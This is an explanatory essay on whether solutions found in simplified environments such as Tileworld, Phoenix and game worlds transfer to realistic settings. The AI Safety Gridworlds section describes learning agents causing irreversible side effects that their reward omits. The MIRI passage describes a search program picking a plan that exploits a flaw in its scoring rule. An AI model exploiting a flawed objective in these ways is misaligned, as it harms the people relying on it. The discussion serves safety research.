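# Whether solutions found in simplified environments transfer to realistic worlds

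## What it means for a solution to transfer

When a problem is too complicated to study whole, people often study a simpler version of it. Roboticists train walking machines in physics simulators, programmers compare learning algorithms on mazes of a few dozen squares, psychologists show volunteers single images in a darkened booth, and governments test a benefit in one town. Eventually someone claims that what worked in the simple setting will also work in the complicated one. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), psychology, philosophy of science and decision theory have all argued about when to believe that claim.

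In AI, the argument took a definite shape around 1990, when researchers on planning (the design of programs that choose sequences of actions) began to run experiments in test beds, which are simulated worlds with adjustable settings. Steve Hanks, Martha Pollack and Paul Cohen debated the practice in "Benchmarks, Test Beds, Controlled Experimentation, and the Design of Agent Architectures" (*AI Magazine*, Vol. 14 No. 4, 1993). Hanks discussed two experiments with Tileworld, a grid on which a simulated robot moves tiles to holes, described in Pollack and Ringuette's *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). He thought the agents in those experiments were not significant progress in themselves. Any value the experiments had lay in what the designer of a more interesting agent could learn from them, and someone had to argue that there was anything to learn.

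Hanks calls this the *extensibility argument* in a passage that Paul Cohen (1995) reproduces in *Ecological Validity*, a section of his textbook on experimental methods in AI. Its crucial part, Hanks wrote, is the claim that a researcher can study some features of the world in isolation and find principles that still apply after designers relax the test bed's simplifying assumptions. Hanks wrote that experimenters still had to show this was true.

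### The terms, in a car park

A *small world* is an environment built or chosen for study, with few objects, few possible actions and few sources of change. An empty car park is a small world for someone learning to drive. (The decision theorist Leonard Savage used the phrase differently, to mean a decision maker's own coarse description of a choice.) The *target environment* is the realistic setting where the result has to work, such as a town's roads at rush hour. A *solution* is whatever the study produces, which may be a trained driver, a way of training drivers or a piece of advice. A solution *transfers* if it still works in the target environment, and a finding transfers if it is still true there.

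An *attribute* is one characteristic of an environment that can vary, such as how fast things change. Drummond, Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1991), in *Collected Notes from The Benchmarks and Metrics Workshop*, the record of a one-day meeting at NASA's Ames Research Center, listed nine attributes of the tasks an artificial agent might face:

- continuous quantities to manage
- reasoning about space and time
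- deadlines
- gaps in the instructions that the agent must fill by learning
- other agents
- goals and facts that arrive midway
- change that the agent did not cause
- the amount of background knowledge available
- the reliability of sensors and effectors (the parts that act on the world)

They offered the list as a prompt and did not claim it was complete. In his paper for the same workshop, John Laird made finer distinctions between kinds of change, which may be predictable or unpredictable, in step with the agent or out of step, and driven by several processes at several speeds. A test bed with a single parameter for "rate of change" covers only some of these differences.

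*Isolation* means studying one attribute while keeping the others from affecting the result. A learner driver who wants to work on steering can remove traffic by going out on a Sunday morning, hold it fixed by having a friend circle at a steady ten miles an hour, or average it out by practising at random hours and counting mistakes over a month. In Cohen's textbook, two fictional friends disagree about how much this control helps an experimenter. Abigail thinks most factors are noise that random sampling will handle. Fred thinks such control yields only small results, each true only of the system where it was shown. Cohen agrees with Abigail about control. He describes Fred's worry with a term from psychology, *ecological validity*, which means an experiment's power to show how real people act in the real world.

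A *simplifying assumption* is a statement true of the small world and false of the target environment. In the car park, for example, nothing else moves and nobody waits behind the learner. For Tileworld, Hanks listed the assumptions that the agent has at most four basic actions, never has to reason about side effects, gets complete and perfect information without effort, and pursues goals that all have the same form and hardly interfere with one another. Some simplifying assumptions are harmless. Others matter because of an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one attribute depends on the level of another. A learner can safely look down at the gear lever in an empty car park, but she may hit a cyclist if she does it on the road, so a month of practice can leave her with a habit that causes harm only later.

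### The argument, premise by premise

Hanks stated the extensibility argument in a single sentence. Spelled out, it has three premises:

1. *Fidelity.* The small world reproduces one attribute of the target environment accurately.
2. *Separability.* A researcher can find out how that attribute matters while the other attributes are absent, fixed or averaged out.
3. *Survival.* The principle that comes out of the study still holds when the simplifying assumptions no longer do.

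Critics of small worlds mostly have different complaints, though these often sound alike. It helps to ask which premise each critic denies.

Roboticists argue about fidelity when they ask whether simulated friction and camera images resemble the real things. Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at MIT, told the 1990 workshop that simulations "are doomed to succeed", a line he credited to David Miller, who had taken it from Takeo Kanade. Brooks complained partly that simulated agents get too little sensation. David Chapman of Teleos Research made a subtler complaint in a position paper that Drummond and colleagues printed. Experimenters who want an uncertain world usually add random variation and spread it evenly. Chapman argued that real unpredictability comes mostly from not knowing enough, and that it has patterns, absent from uniform noise, that people learn to use even when they cannot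 explain them. If he is right, a test bed with the correct amount of uncertainty can still have the wrong kind, which makes the small world harder than the real one.

Chapman also denied separability, the long-disputed premise that one attribute can be studied by itself. This objection would stand even if every simulated attribute were accurate. "Toy domains are, I believe, too hard because they are too simple," he wrote. He had helped write Sonja and Pengi, two programs that play video games, and he attributed their success to features of the games: most objects do not matter at any given moment, the ones that do are easy to spot, and nothing moves far between one glance and the next. On this view, a researcher who removes perception to study action alone also removes what made sensible action possible. Ulric Neisser had made a similar point about psychology in 1976, in a passage that Cohen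 quotes. A display that flashes an image for a tiny fraction of a second leaves the viewer "cut off from ordinary environmental support", so findings about the viewer's visual system may have little bearing on ordinary seeing.

Cohen wrote that Neisser and Hanks were saying the same thing, which is nearly right. But Hanks also remarked that the planning algorithm in the Tileworld experiments was feasible only because the test bed was so simple, which bears on whether a solution survives in a realistic world. Consider an agent that compares every possible sequence of ten actions. Increasing the number of basic actions from four to forty increases the number of sequences from about a million to about ten million billion. The method would then run out of time even if the simulation were accurate and the attribute under study were perfectly separable.

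Survival is also at issue when decision theorists ask whether the best choice in Savage's coarse description stays best in a finer one, and when researchers doubt that a ranking of algorithms on small mazes predicts their ranking on large problems. Arguments about language-model agents (programs in which a language model picks the actions) tend to involve both fidelity and survival, since simulated websites and users differ from real ones in both content and scale.

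### Five things that might transfer

A good deal of the disagreement comes from leaving open what is supposed to transfer. Marilyn Walker, in *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning*, quotes a second passage from Hanks, with three things that an experimenter must show. The relationship she found between agent and world has to hold beyond the particular agent, world and problem she used. Her solution has to work when the same problem turns up in a larger world. And the relationship has to guide the design of a larger, more realistic agent. Walker took these for different wordings of one demand, that results should generalise. That seems too quick, because a relationship, a working solution and a piece of design advice can each survive the move without the others. The possibilities run roughly from most to least demanding:

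| What transfers | In the driving example |
|---|---|
| The same controller | The learner drives in town with no further lessons |
| The same algorithm, retrained | The lesson plan from the car park works again when an instructor repeats it on the road |
| The ranking of methods | Lesson plan A beats lesson plan B in both places |
| The direction of an effect | More clutch practice means fewer stalls in both places, by whatever amount |
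| A design principle | "Teach one control at a time" helps someone write a good road course |

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) makes a recent claim of the most demanding kind, that agents carried what they had learned in wholly invented worlds over to real search tasks. It describes a language model that simulates an environment for a second model to practise in. The developers also report that when they used the simulator to create difficulties on purpose, training raised scores by 12.3 on MCPMark and 16.3 on WideSearch, which are benchmarks of tool use and web research. The gains shrank when the simulator began from a thin description of the starting state, as the fidelity premise implies. These figures are the developers' own, and they measure improvement. An agent can gain from practice in a small world and still do much worse in the target environment than it did in practice. "It transferred"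 may mean that practice helped or that performance held up, and people do not always say which.

A far weaker claim concerns only the direction in which behaviour changes as environments become more realistic. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) studies agents that learn in simulated worlds of differing realism. Systematic generalisation, the ability to handle familiar elements in unfamiliar combinations, emerged most readily in the more realistic worlds. The authors call this "at least suggestive" that similar agents would behave in similar ways as they move towards learning in the real world, but they concede that their agents' data were not real and that the set-up does not directly reflect the challenges of robotics. Their caution seems right, because a trend measured among simulations may not continue outside the range measured.

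Design principles require the least detail, but an experimenter has to be looking for one. In *The Purposes of Experiments* (1995), another section of the same textbook, Cohen imagines a researcher who compares the speed of a genetic algorithm (a search method modelled on natural selection) with that of backpropagation (the usual way to train a neural network). Asked why, the researcher replies that lots of people use each kind of algorithm. The next question is how those people will use the result, and Cohen ends the conversation there because the answer will show whether the researcher had any further reason for the comparison. If not, Cohen calls it a face value experiment. He contrasts it with studies of identical twins reared apart, where the measurements make sense only because someone wants to know how much of behaviour is genetic. He thinks the results of face value experiments generalise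 only by chance. The researcher's comparison produces at most a ranking of the two algorithms, and if that ranking changes on the next problem, the experiment offers no other finding to use.

The table is ordered by how much detail has to survive, but success in a higher row does not guarantee success in a lower one. Suppose controller A completes 90% of its tasks in a simulator and 60% on a real robot, while controller B completes 80% in the simulator and 70% on the robot. Controller A has partly transferred, but the ranking has reversed. Both controllers could also fail completely on the robot, while the algorithm that produced them does well once an engineer retrains it there.

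Walker's experiments contain a split of this sort, though all her comparisons lie within one test bed. In that test bed, Design-World, two simulated agents with limited working memory agree on furniture for a two-room house. An agent can either leave out or state what its partner already knows or could work out. Walker had reason to take the second option seriously, since about 12% of what people said in 55 dialogues from a radio programme on personal finance was redundant in this sense.

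When talking took a lot of effort and the task was forgiving, agents that repeated a known reason for each proposal did worse than agents that didn't, at both low and high levels of memory. But when the task required both agents to hold the same reasons, the agents that repeated them did much better, and they kept an advantage even when talking took a lot of effort.

A broader principle was better supported. Walker hypothesized that agents draw inferences only from what is currently in working memory, so stating the premises aloud should help when a task depends on difficult inferences that both agents have to make. On the hardest version of that task, it helped at every level of memory, even when talking was penalized. Walker had not predicted that it would help the agents with the most memory, but without it they tended to draw different conclusions from the same facts. However, the successful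 strategy refers specifically to matching pairs of furniture, so it could not be used unchanged in another domain. Walker acknowledges this and proposes replacing the furniture-specific clauses with a more general inference.

Answers to Hanks's question fall into three groups. Defenders of small worlds, such as Pat Langley at the 1990 workshop, hold that real-world problems do little to explain why one method beats another, and that researchers often need artificial domains whose characteristics they can vary systematically. Opponents, including Brooks and, in his writing on toy domains, Chapman, hold that simplification removes or distorts what matters in real problems and leads researchers to work on the wrong problems. Others hold that transfer depends on conditions that researchers can state. Walker, for example, expects her results to extend to other artificial agents "to the extent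 that those agents exhibit similar cognitive properties".

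## The case for experiments in small worlds

By 1990 many groups had built an *agent architecture*, a general design for programs that sense, reason and act, and they usually argued for their design by showing it at work. Defenders of small worlds object that demonstrating a big system proves the whole can do the job, but doesn't show which part is responsible. Similarly, if nearly all of a driving school's pupils pass, the cause might be the lesson plan, one gifted instructor or the quiet roads around the test centre.

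In informal notes that Drummond and colleagues printed after the 1990 workshop, Paul Rosenbloom, who helped build an architecture called Soar, wrote that most architectures can do just about anything if the programmer is ingenious enough. So when an architecture performs a task, someone has to work out whether the architecture supplied the ability, merely supported it, or had nothing to do with it. Until someone does, Rosenbloom thought, nobody can interpret data on which architectures pass which benchmarks. He had tried to do this for Soar and reported that it "definitely isn't easy".

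In *Benchmarks Are Not Enough*, a paper they sent to the workshop, Paul Cohen and Adele Howe complained that the usual hypothesis in AI had the form "X is sufficient to produce Y", and that researchers confirmed it by building X and watching Y happen. Hardly anyone checked whether an alternative to X would also produce Y. Cohen and Howe thought benchmarks would help a little by standardising demonstrations, but would not end the reliance on demonstrations. They also objected that designers aiming at a benchmark tend to treat odd behaviour as a bug and remove it, although it is a good source of new hypotheses. They wanted experimenters to measure both performance and the factors they believed were responsible for it.

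Pat Langley proposed finding those factors by deliberately varying the system and its surroundings. An experimenter can remove a component and see what gets worse, or keep the system intact and add obstacles, make its wheels slip more often or speed up the world around it. Langley expected that one method would seldom perform best everywhere, so the useful result would be a statement of when each method does. He thought planning research was only entering its first stage, in which people would find rough regularities of that kind. Later they might find quantitative relations that predict performance in situations nobody has observed, and eventually a theory that explains those relations. The early stages can take place entirely inside artificial domains, but Hanks's demand for an argument begins to apply when researchers make predictions about unobserved situations.

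Some people at the workshop did not want to separate causes in this way. Jaime Carbonell, Tom Mitchell and Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University proposed measuring a system together with its human developer. They would time the pair from when it received an unfamiliar task until the system could do the task by itself, deliberately combining reprogramming and running time. The measure rewards breadth, which is much of what people want from an intelligent system. But if one pair took a week and another took a month, nobody could tell from the result whether the program or the programmer had made the difference.

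### Nine attributes as nine settings

The list of nine task attributes in the workshop notes gives Langley's method something to work on. Drummond and colleagues phrased most of them as questions about a task, such as whether it imposes deadlines. To study one attribute in isolation, a researcher has to turn the question into a setting with at least two levels. For a robot that delivers parcels in an office building, the settings might look like this:

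| Attribute | An easy level | A hard level |
|---|---|---|
| Resource management | Unlimited battery | A battery that lasts half a shift |
| Geometric and temporal reasoning | One straight corridor | Six floors and a lift with a timetable |
| Deadlines | Any time will do | A parcel is worthless after ten minutes |
| Opportunity for learning | The robot starts with a full map | The robot must discover the layout |
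| Multiple agency | One robot | Several robots sharing the corridors |
| Informability | The robot knows every order at the start | Orders arrive during the shift |
| Dynamic environment | Doors stay as they are | People open and close doors |
| Amount of knowledge | Room numbers are enough | The robot must know who works with whom |
| Reliability of sensors and effectors | Wheels never slip | Wheels slip one time in ten |

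An experimenter studying deadlines picks that row, runs the robot at both levels and keeps the other eight rows fixed. If the robot delivers fewer parcels at one level, the cause is either the deadline or chance, and repeated runs make chance an unlikely explanation. In a real office, the experimenter cannot vary the deadline alone. Busy Mondays bring tight deadlines, crowded corridors and flat batteries together, so a robot that does badly on Mondays could be failing for any of those reasons.

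Some rows cover more than one setting. The workshop notes distinguish a deadline after which a goal is worth nothing from a goal whose value declines gradually, and a robot might handle one but not the other. An experimenter therefore has to decide what "deadline" means before varying it, whereas people who study only finished systems can easily put off that decision.

Isolating attributes also saves work. Testing every combination of nine attributes at three levels each takes 3⁹, or 19,683, environments. Changing one attribute at a time from a single baseline takes 19, the baseline plus two other levels for each attribute. The smaller set is enough only if interactions between attributes are weak, and the experimenter has to defend that assumption separately.

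In her talk at the workshop, *Tunable Benchmarks for Agent Evaluation*, Martha Pollack argued that the right design for an agent depends on its environment and tasks, so researchers should look for correlations between design choices and environmental factors. A benchmark with fixed conditions can identify the best design only for those conditions, so Pollack wanted benchmarks with adjustable conditions. Her stated goal was a mapping that designers could use to look up the remaining design choices once they knew the environment and some facts about the agent, such as how fast it thinks compared with how fast it acts.

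### Tileworld

Her example was Tileworld, a grid containing tiles, holes and obstacles. A robot earns points by pushing tiles into holes, and each hole has its own value. Objects appear and disappear while the robot works, at rates the researcher chooses. The researcher also controls how predictable these changes are, how evenly difficulty and value are spread over the tasks, and whether time limits are hard or soft.

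Filling holes in a grid has no practical use in itself, but in slides that Drummond and colleagues reproduced, Pollack matched the parts of Tileworld to those of a robot delivery problem. The appearance of a hole represents a delivery request, the hole's position is the destination, the tile is the object to deliver and the grid is the building's hallways. She also listed logistics planning, handling malfunctions and scheduling loads as problems that Tileworld could represent.

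The early Tileworld covered only some of the nine attributes. Researchers could directly control deadlines and change in the environment, and new goals arrived during a run because holes kept appearing. There was only one robot. Pollack listed unreliable perception, learning and a hostile environment as things to add.

The defenders disagreed about how much to leave out. David Hart and Cohen described a much richer test bed, Phoenix, in another paper for the workshop. It simulated forest fires in Yellowstone National Park on a map made from military survey data. Fires spread faster uphill and through brush, and a simulated fire chief sent out bulldozers to cut firebreaks. Some events took seconds and others took days, so a bulldozer had to follow a road without straying while planning several hours of work. The researchers could still control conditions by writing a script that fixed where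 a fire started, when the wind changed and how many bulldozers were available, and they could reuse it in later tests. By June 1990 they had data from over two thousand episodes.

In a slide about Phoenix, Pollack called it "complex!" and objected that it was tied closely to firefighting and that its measures of success were not well defined. The objection is reasonable, because a planner that saves forest in Phoenix may succeed because of some fact about fire. But Phoenix also weakens the usual complaint about experiments in small worlds. If researchers can script and repeat a fire with a changing wind and a team of bulldozers, a controlled experiment does not require a world as bare as a grid. Pollack chose to make Tileworld bare so that results would not depend on the particulars of one domain.

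### When to think again

Most work with Tileworld was about when a robot should stop to reconsider its plan. Suppose the robot is pushing a tile towards a hole worth 20 points, ten steps away, when a hole worth 50 points opens behind it. The robot could stop to compare the two, but either hole may close while it does so. It could also ignore the new hole and keep going, which saves time but sometimes means scoring 30 points less. In a world that changes constantly, the robot has to reconsider often enough to drop plans that no longer make sense, but not so often that it never finishes anything.

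In 1988 the philosopher Michael Bratman, with David Israel and Pollack, proposed a strategy called *filtering*. An agent commits to the goals it has adopted and screens out new, conflicting options without examining them carefully. A second rule, an override, lets through any option that looks important enough at first glance. In the example, if the override admitted only holes worth at least three times the present one, the robot would carry on to its 20 points.

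*Introducing the Tileworld* described the first experiments with a version of this strategy. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the right way to decide when to reason depends largely on the environment, and they built the test bed so that they could adjust agent and environment separately. The first version's simplicity made it easy to control but also removed most of what they wanted to study. Its robot had only one kind of goal and received the same score for a given hole however it filled it. As Pollack later acknowledged, the robot had very little to deliberate about, so the experimenters could hardly measure what extra deliberation was worth.

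In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents with different degrees of commitment. A *bold* agent finished its current plan before reconsidering, while a *cautious* agent reconsidered after every step. To compare results across worlds with different numbers of holes, they defined *effectiveness* as the agent's score divided by the total value of all the holes that appeared during the run. They expressed the world's rate of change as the speed of its clock relative to the agent's.

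Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents kept stopping to look for changes that had not happened. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents could do better, since they noticed when a hole had closed and gave up on it. Neither policy was best in general, and an experiment that tested only one rate of change could have made either look better, depending on the rate.

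Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, set out to repeat this work in a richer grid. The robot burned fuel and had to visit a filling station. It could carry several tiles at once, but a heavier load used more fuel. Tiles and holes had shapes, and filling a hole earned more points if the tiles matched its shape. The robot could also earn points by building stockpiles of tiles at chosen places. Each feature gave the robot more to reason about, and Pollack added only those the planned experiments needed.

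She varied the strength of the agent's commitment (14 levels) and the average rate of change in the world (11 levels). She ran each of the 154 combinations 51 times, for a total of 7,854 runs. Each run lasted 80,000 ticks, a tick being the time the robot takes to move one square. Preliminary tests had established how long each run had to be, and how many runs she needed, for the averages to settle. It is hard to imagine a comparable experiment with physical robots in 1990s office corridors.

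More committed agents tended to score higher. The size of the advantage depended on the rate of change, and the statistical comparison between the most and the least committed agents shows where it was clear:

| Rate of change | t statistic | Reported significance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.12 | p < 0.15 |
| 3 | 3.13 | p < 0.0025 |
| 10 | 5.73 | p < 0.0005 |
| 20 | 7.00 | p < 0.0005 |
| 40 | 3.16 | p < 0.0005 |
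| 50 | 2.26 | p < 0.02 |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.71 | p < 0.25 |

The t statistic compares the difference between two averages with the variation among runs, so a larger value is stronger evidence that the difference is not due to chance. At the slowest setting, the scores varied widely because the world sometimes developed in a way that let the robot finish every task. At the fastest setting, both agents failed at nearly everything. Between these settings, the value of commitment rose and then fell, but it never became negative in the range Pollack tested.

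An experimenter who tested only a rate of 1 or 60 might have concluded that commitment makes no difference, and one who tested only a rate of 20 might have concluded that it plainly helps. Pollack also found that, beyond a certain point, making an agent more committed did not improve its score, and making it less committed did not lower it.

### What the experimenters expected to transfer

Pollack expected a pattern from Tileworld to recur in other domains. Nobody proposed installing a Tileworld agent in a delivery robot, or expected a hospital robot to be as effective as an agent on a grid. She explained the rise and fall of the curve by two competing influences. As a world speeds up, more options arrive and there is less time to consider them, so an agent gains more by ignoring most of them. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, so each good opportunity the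 filter rejects is a greater loss. Pollack expected similar influences to compete in other domains. She planned to look at the shape of the curve and the position of its peak there, because these would show how the burden of reasoning compares with the loss from missed opportunities.

Of the five things that might transfer, this result offers two, the direction of an effect and a design principle. Pollack stated the claim modestly. She called filtering feasible "at least within the Tileworld" and thought the result made it worth investigating in more complex systems. She compared the agents to learn when commitment helps, so this was not what Cohen, in *The Purposes of Experiments*, called a face value experiment.

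She had some support. One simplifying assumption on Hanks's list was that the robot's goals all had the same form. The richer grid dropped that assumption, and commitment still helped. The finding therefore held without one of the several assumptions, though both worlds were grids with tiles.

The results at high speed agree less well. Cautious agents could outperform bold ones in Kinny and Georgeff's fast worlds, while in Pollack's the advantage of commitment shrank but did not reverse. The override may account for the difference, because it let a committed agent respond to an exceptional opportunity. The richer choices may also have made reconsidering take longer. A designer planning for a very fast environment would have drawn different conclusions from the two versions of the test bed.

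Pollack's explanation of the curve also came after the data. Her experiment varied the rate of change, which affects both how much the agent loses by reasoning and how much it loses by missing opportunities, but it did not vary the two losses separately. A direct test would slow the agent's thinking while holding the world's speed fixed, and check whether the peak moved as the explanation implies. Tileworld was well suited to such a test, which is the defenders' point. Pollack wrote that she had given up realism, "in the short run, at least", for enough control to experiment systematically.

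### When failure is informative

Defenders also argue that if a method fails in a simple world, there is little reason to trust it in a complicated one. This argument does not depend on successes transferring.

Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind used this argument in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents eight small grids for testing whether learning agents behave safely. In one grid, a box blocks the way to a goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can never retrieve it, and a slightly longer route leaves the box movable. The agent's reward depends only on reaching the goal and the time taken. A second score, hidden from the agent, also penalises the irreversible push. Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and neither solved the set of grids satisfactorily. They regarded such environments as minimal safety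 checks, reasoning that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in them is also unlikely to behave safely in the real world.

This argument is probabilistic, but it becomes a proof if every situation in the small world also occurs in the target environment. A method that fails in the small world then fails somewhere in the target too. For example, a program that gets lists of three numbers wrong cannot correctly sort every list, so there is no need to test it on a million numbers.

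Even then the proof gives only a minimum for how often the method fails. If small-world situations make up a share *p* of the target, and the method fails in a share *f* of them, its failure rate in the target is at least *p* × *f*. Suppose that empty car parks account for 2% of the situations a driver meets, and a learner goes wrong in half of them. She will go wrong in at least 1% of all situations, but we can't tell from the car park how she will do in the other 98%. A guaranteed failure rate of at least 1% may be tolerable for a parcel robot, but it rules out the method for a system that could kill someone by failing once, which is why the argument appeals to people who work on safety.

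The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a target environment may not contain the small world at all. No office consists of one box, one goal and no people. The grid only resembles part of an office, which is not enough for the proof to apply. In the box example, the agent had no information it could use to learn that the push was bad, but a robot in a real office might see people move boxes back or hear somebody object. David Chapman's claim that toy domains are too hard applies here, because a method that relies on such information will fail where a designer has removed it.

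Leike and colleagues could answer that real designers also write rewards that omit something important, and that an agent which simply maximises its reward will then do the same kind of damage. That is a good answer for this kind of agent, but it depends on an explanation of the failure that would also have to hold in the office. So without containment, failures need an argument for transfer as much as successes do.

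### Problems with the limits removed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit group that studies the safety of advanced AI, simplified in a different way, by assuming unlimited computing power. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares, then its executive director, asked readers to imagine programming a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. Even with that much computing power, nobody knew how to write a program that would reliably pursue this simple goal. Soares concluded that researchers did not yet understand some part of the problem, and that they should try to solve it without limits on computing before they worried about efficiency.

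Any program that works on an ordinary computer would also work on one with unlimited power, with the extra power left unused. Removing the limit can therefore only add solutions, so a proof that no program works with unlimited power also proves that none works with limited power.

Soares's point was that nobody knew a solution, which is weaker than a proof that none is possible. People sometimes obtain a working program without knowing how to write one, as when they train a neural network on examples. He would object that a powerful system nobody understands is dangerous, and he may be right, but that is a separate argument about risk.

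The inference also fails for a particular program that uses whatever computing power it has. Suppose the program searches for the plan with the highest score, but its scoring rule has a rare flaw. On a small machine, it examines a thousand plans and picks a sensible one. On the Jupiter-sized machine, it examines every plan and picks the one that exploits the flaw. Its failure without limits doesn't show that it fails with them, but it does suggest that the program may fail on a larger computer.

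Soares uses chess to show how the approach can succeed. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by following every line of play to its end. The method was impractical, but programmers could search part of the way and estimate the rest, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The design principle transferred after 47 years of work on the limits Shannon had set aside. One success chosen in hindsight doesn't show how often this happens.

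### A model that failed the games

Language models offer a recent test of how much a failure in a simple world reveals. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. The April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that the best score by any leading model at the time was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026).

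METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, put the model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026). This means the model is estimated to complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours. Someone who trusted the argument from failure might have wrongly expected little from such a model in longer and messier work. The proof behind that argument requires the simplified environment to be part of the realistic one. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and ordinary software work doesn't include unfamiliar games with hidden rules.

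One weakness of the comparison is that METR's tasks are also a test suite that researchers chose and score, so the 12-hour figure does not show how the model performs in a company's messy code. The two figures show only that failure in one test environment did not predict failure in another. The game score would still refute a broader claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could learn any task that people can learn, since the games are among those tasks.

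The failure was also short-lived. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7% on the games with the Foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. One model's low score in March was therefore poor evidence of what later language models could do. With another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in context, the same model scored 99.9% on the same day. The 37-point difference means that a low score may be partly due to the harness, so Rosenbloom's question about credit applies to failures too.

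## The case against experiments in small worlds

Failure in a small world can mislead researchers, but critics of small worlds think success misleads them more often. The critics disagree about why, and about what researchers should do instead, so a good answer to one may not answer the others. Steve Hanks asked experimenters for an argument they had not yet given. David Chapman wanted a different kind of test bed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought one popular plan for using small worlds could never work, and Rodney Brooks wanted researchers to build robots.

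### A planner that depends on an easy world

Hanks attributed the Tileworld planner's success to conditions that are rare in realistic settings, such as perfect information and goals that hardly interfere with one another. That success is therefore weak evidence of how the planner would do elsewhere, and anyone who thinks the experiments matter has to give another reason.

These conveniences save a planner a great deal of work. Suppose a robot has eight parcels to deliver. It can plan eight separate trips if no delivery affects another. But if deliveries do affect one another, perhaps because the battery runs down or one parcel sits on top of the next, an exhaustive planner has to compare 40,320 orders. Suppose also that ten doors along the way may be open or shut, and the robot can't tell which until it arrives. Checking every order against all 1,024 combinations of open and shut doors takes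 more than 41 million comparisons. Clever planners avoid most of this work, but only when the problem has some feature they can exploit, whereas Tileworld's designers removed the work in advance.

Hanks left open whether the results would transfer, but more runs on the same grid could not settle it.

Pollack and Cohen, Hanks's partners in the 1993 debate, both took his demand for an argument seriously. In *Ecological Validity*, Cohen agreed that experimenters should not give up relevance for control. He put some of the blame on methods like his own. Books like his, he wrote, encourage well-designed experiments that can turn out "utterly vacuous", just as sports cars encourage fast driving. His remedy was to start from a research question, since other people who ask similar questions will probably care about the answer. This protects well against pointless experiments, but it doesn't meet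 Hanks's demand, because a researcher with an excellent question about hospital robots can still get an answer that is true only of grids.

Pollack's approach comes closer. The 1990 slides that Drummond and colleagues reproduced show that, besides adding features to Tileworld, she planned to try the method in environments without tight time limits. She knew of a version of Tileworld at NASA with a much richer set of goals, but noted that its settings and measures were harder to specify. Adding features gradually keeps the experiment controlled and lets an experimenter relax one of Hanks's assumptions at a time to see whether the finding holds. This is probably the best reply to Hanks, but it is slow, since Pollack's richer grid kept most of the assumptions he listed.

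The steps also need a scale that applies outside the test bed. *Specification of a test environment and performance measures for perturbation-tolerant cognitive agents* (2004) argues that Phoenix, the firefighting simulation, has no general method for measuring how complex or changeable its environments are, and that Tileworld partly shares this defect. A designer who knows that commitment clearly helps when Tileworld's rate of change is 20 and hardly helps when it is 60 would still have to work out which rate corresponds to a hospital corridor.

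### Too hard because too simple

Chapman thought that toy domains give a false picture of what is difficult. In 1987 he and Philip Agre had described Pengo, the video game that their program Pengi played, as complex, uncertain and fast. In his 1990 workshop paper *On Choosing Domains for Agents*, he argued that it was a mistake to concentrate on such descriptions, because they list only obstacles. A designer who knows only that an environment is uncertain and fast can do no more than have the agent search through possible plans, and the search quickly becomes hopeless. Yet people and animals act sensibly all the time. Chapman concluded that researchers had set themselves the wrong problem, one so general that neither people nor computers could solve it.

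His two programs show what he thought the general problem leaves out. Pengo has a large number of ice cubes, any of which might become important. Amazon, the game Sonja played, has monsters, ghosts and fireballs. A conventional planner would describe every object and deduce what each might do next. Sonja ran small visual checks, such as whether it had a clear shot at a monster, and examined only a tiny part of the screen at once. This was enough because the objects that mattered had a distinctive colour or position, or moved while most other things stayed still. An object's appearance was also a good guide to its behaviour, so Sonja could predict events with simple geometry.

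Suppose an experimenter simplifies such a game by replacing the screen with a list of 200 objects and their coordinates. The program no longer needs vision, but the entries all look alike, so it has to work out by reasoning which three matter. The original game was easier to play, although it was more complicated. Chapman meant this when he called toy domains "too hard because they are too simple". Complexity defeats a program that searches, but another kind of program can use it to pick out what matters.

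He objects to evenly spread noise for the same reason. Suppose a robot's wheels slip on one step in ten. If every square of a simulated floor has a 10% chance of causing a slip, no route is safer than another of the same length. In a real building, the slips might all happen near an entrance where people bring in rain. The average could be the same, but the robot can learn to go round the wet patch. An experimenter who tested learning on the evenly slippery floor would find learning useless, because there is no safer route to learn. Evenly spread noise can also make a robot seem more reliable than it is, since a robot that copes with occasional slips anywhere may get stuck for good in a place where it slips every time.

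Agre and Horswill (1997) took the idea further in *Lifeworld Analysis*, arguing that agents maintain some of the helpful structure themselves through conventions they follow as they work. A cook who always hangs the knife on the same hook never has to look for it. If an experimenter scatters the utensils at random before each trial to make the trials independent, the cook faces a problem that rarely arises in a working kitchen.

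Chapman's own evidence comes from small worlds, the games Pengo and Amazon. Their designers wanted people to enjoy playing, so they had good reason to make important things easy to see. Two games can't show how common this is in other domains. Chapman acknowledged that it would take extensive research across domains to say definitely which features his programs relied on, though he expected the ones he listed to hold in many domains most of the time.

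An experimenter can also vary how much help the environment gives, as she would any other attribute. She can make the monsters bright in half the runs and dull in the other half, and measure how much Sonja's score drops. Chapman more or less asked for this. He wanted benchmarks that varied in both the difficulties and the resources they offered, and architectures whose performance would decline gradually as the resources disappeared. His objection is therefore strong against bare grids with evenly spread noise, but much weaker against small worlds in general.

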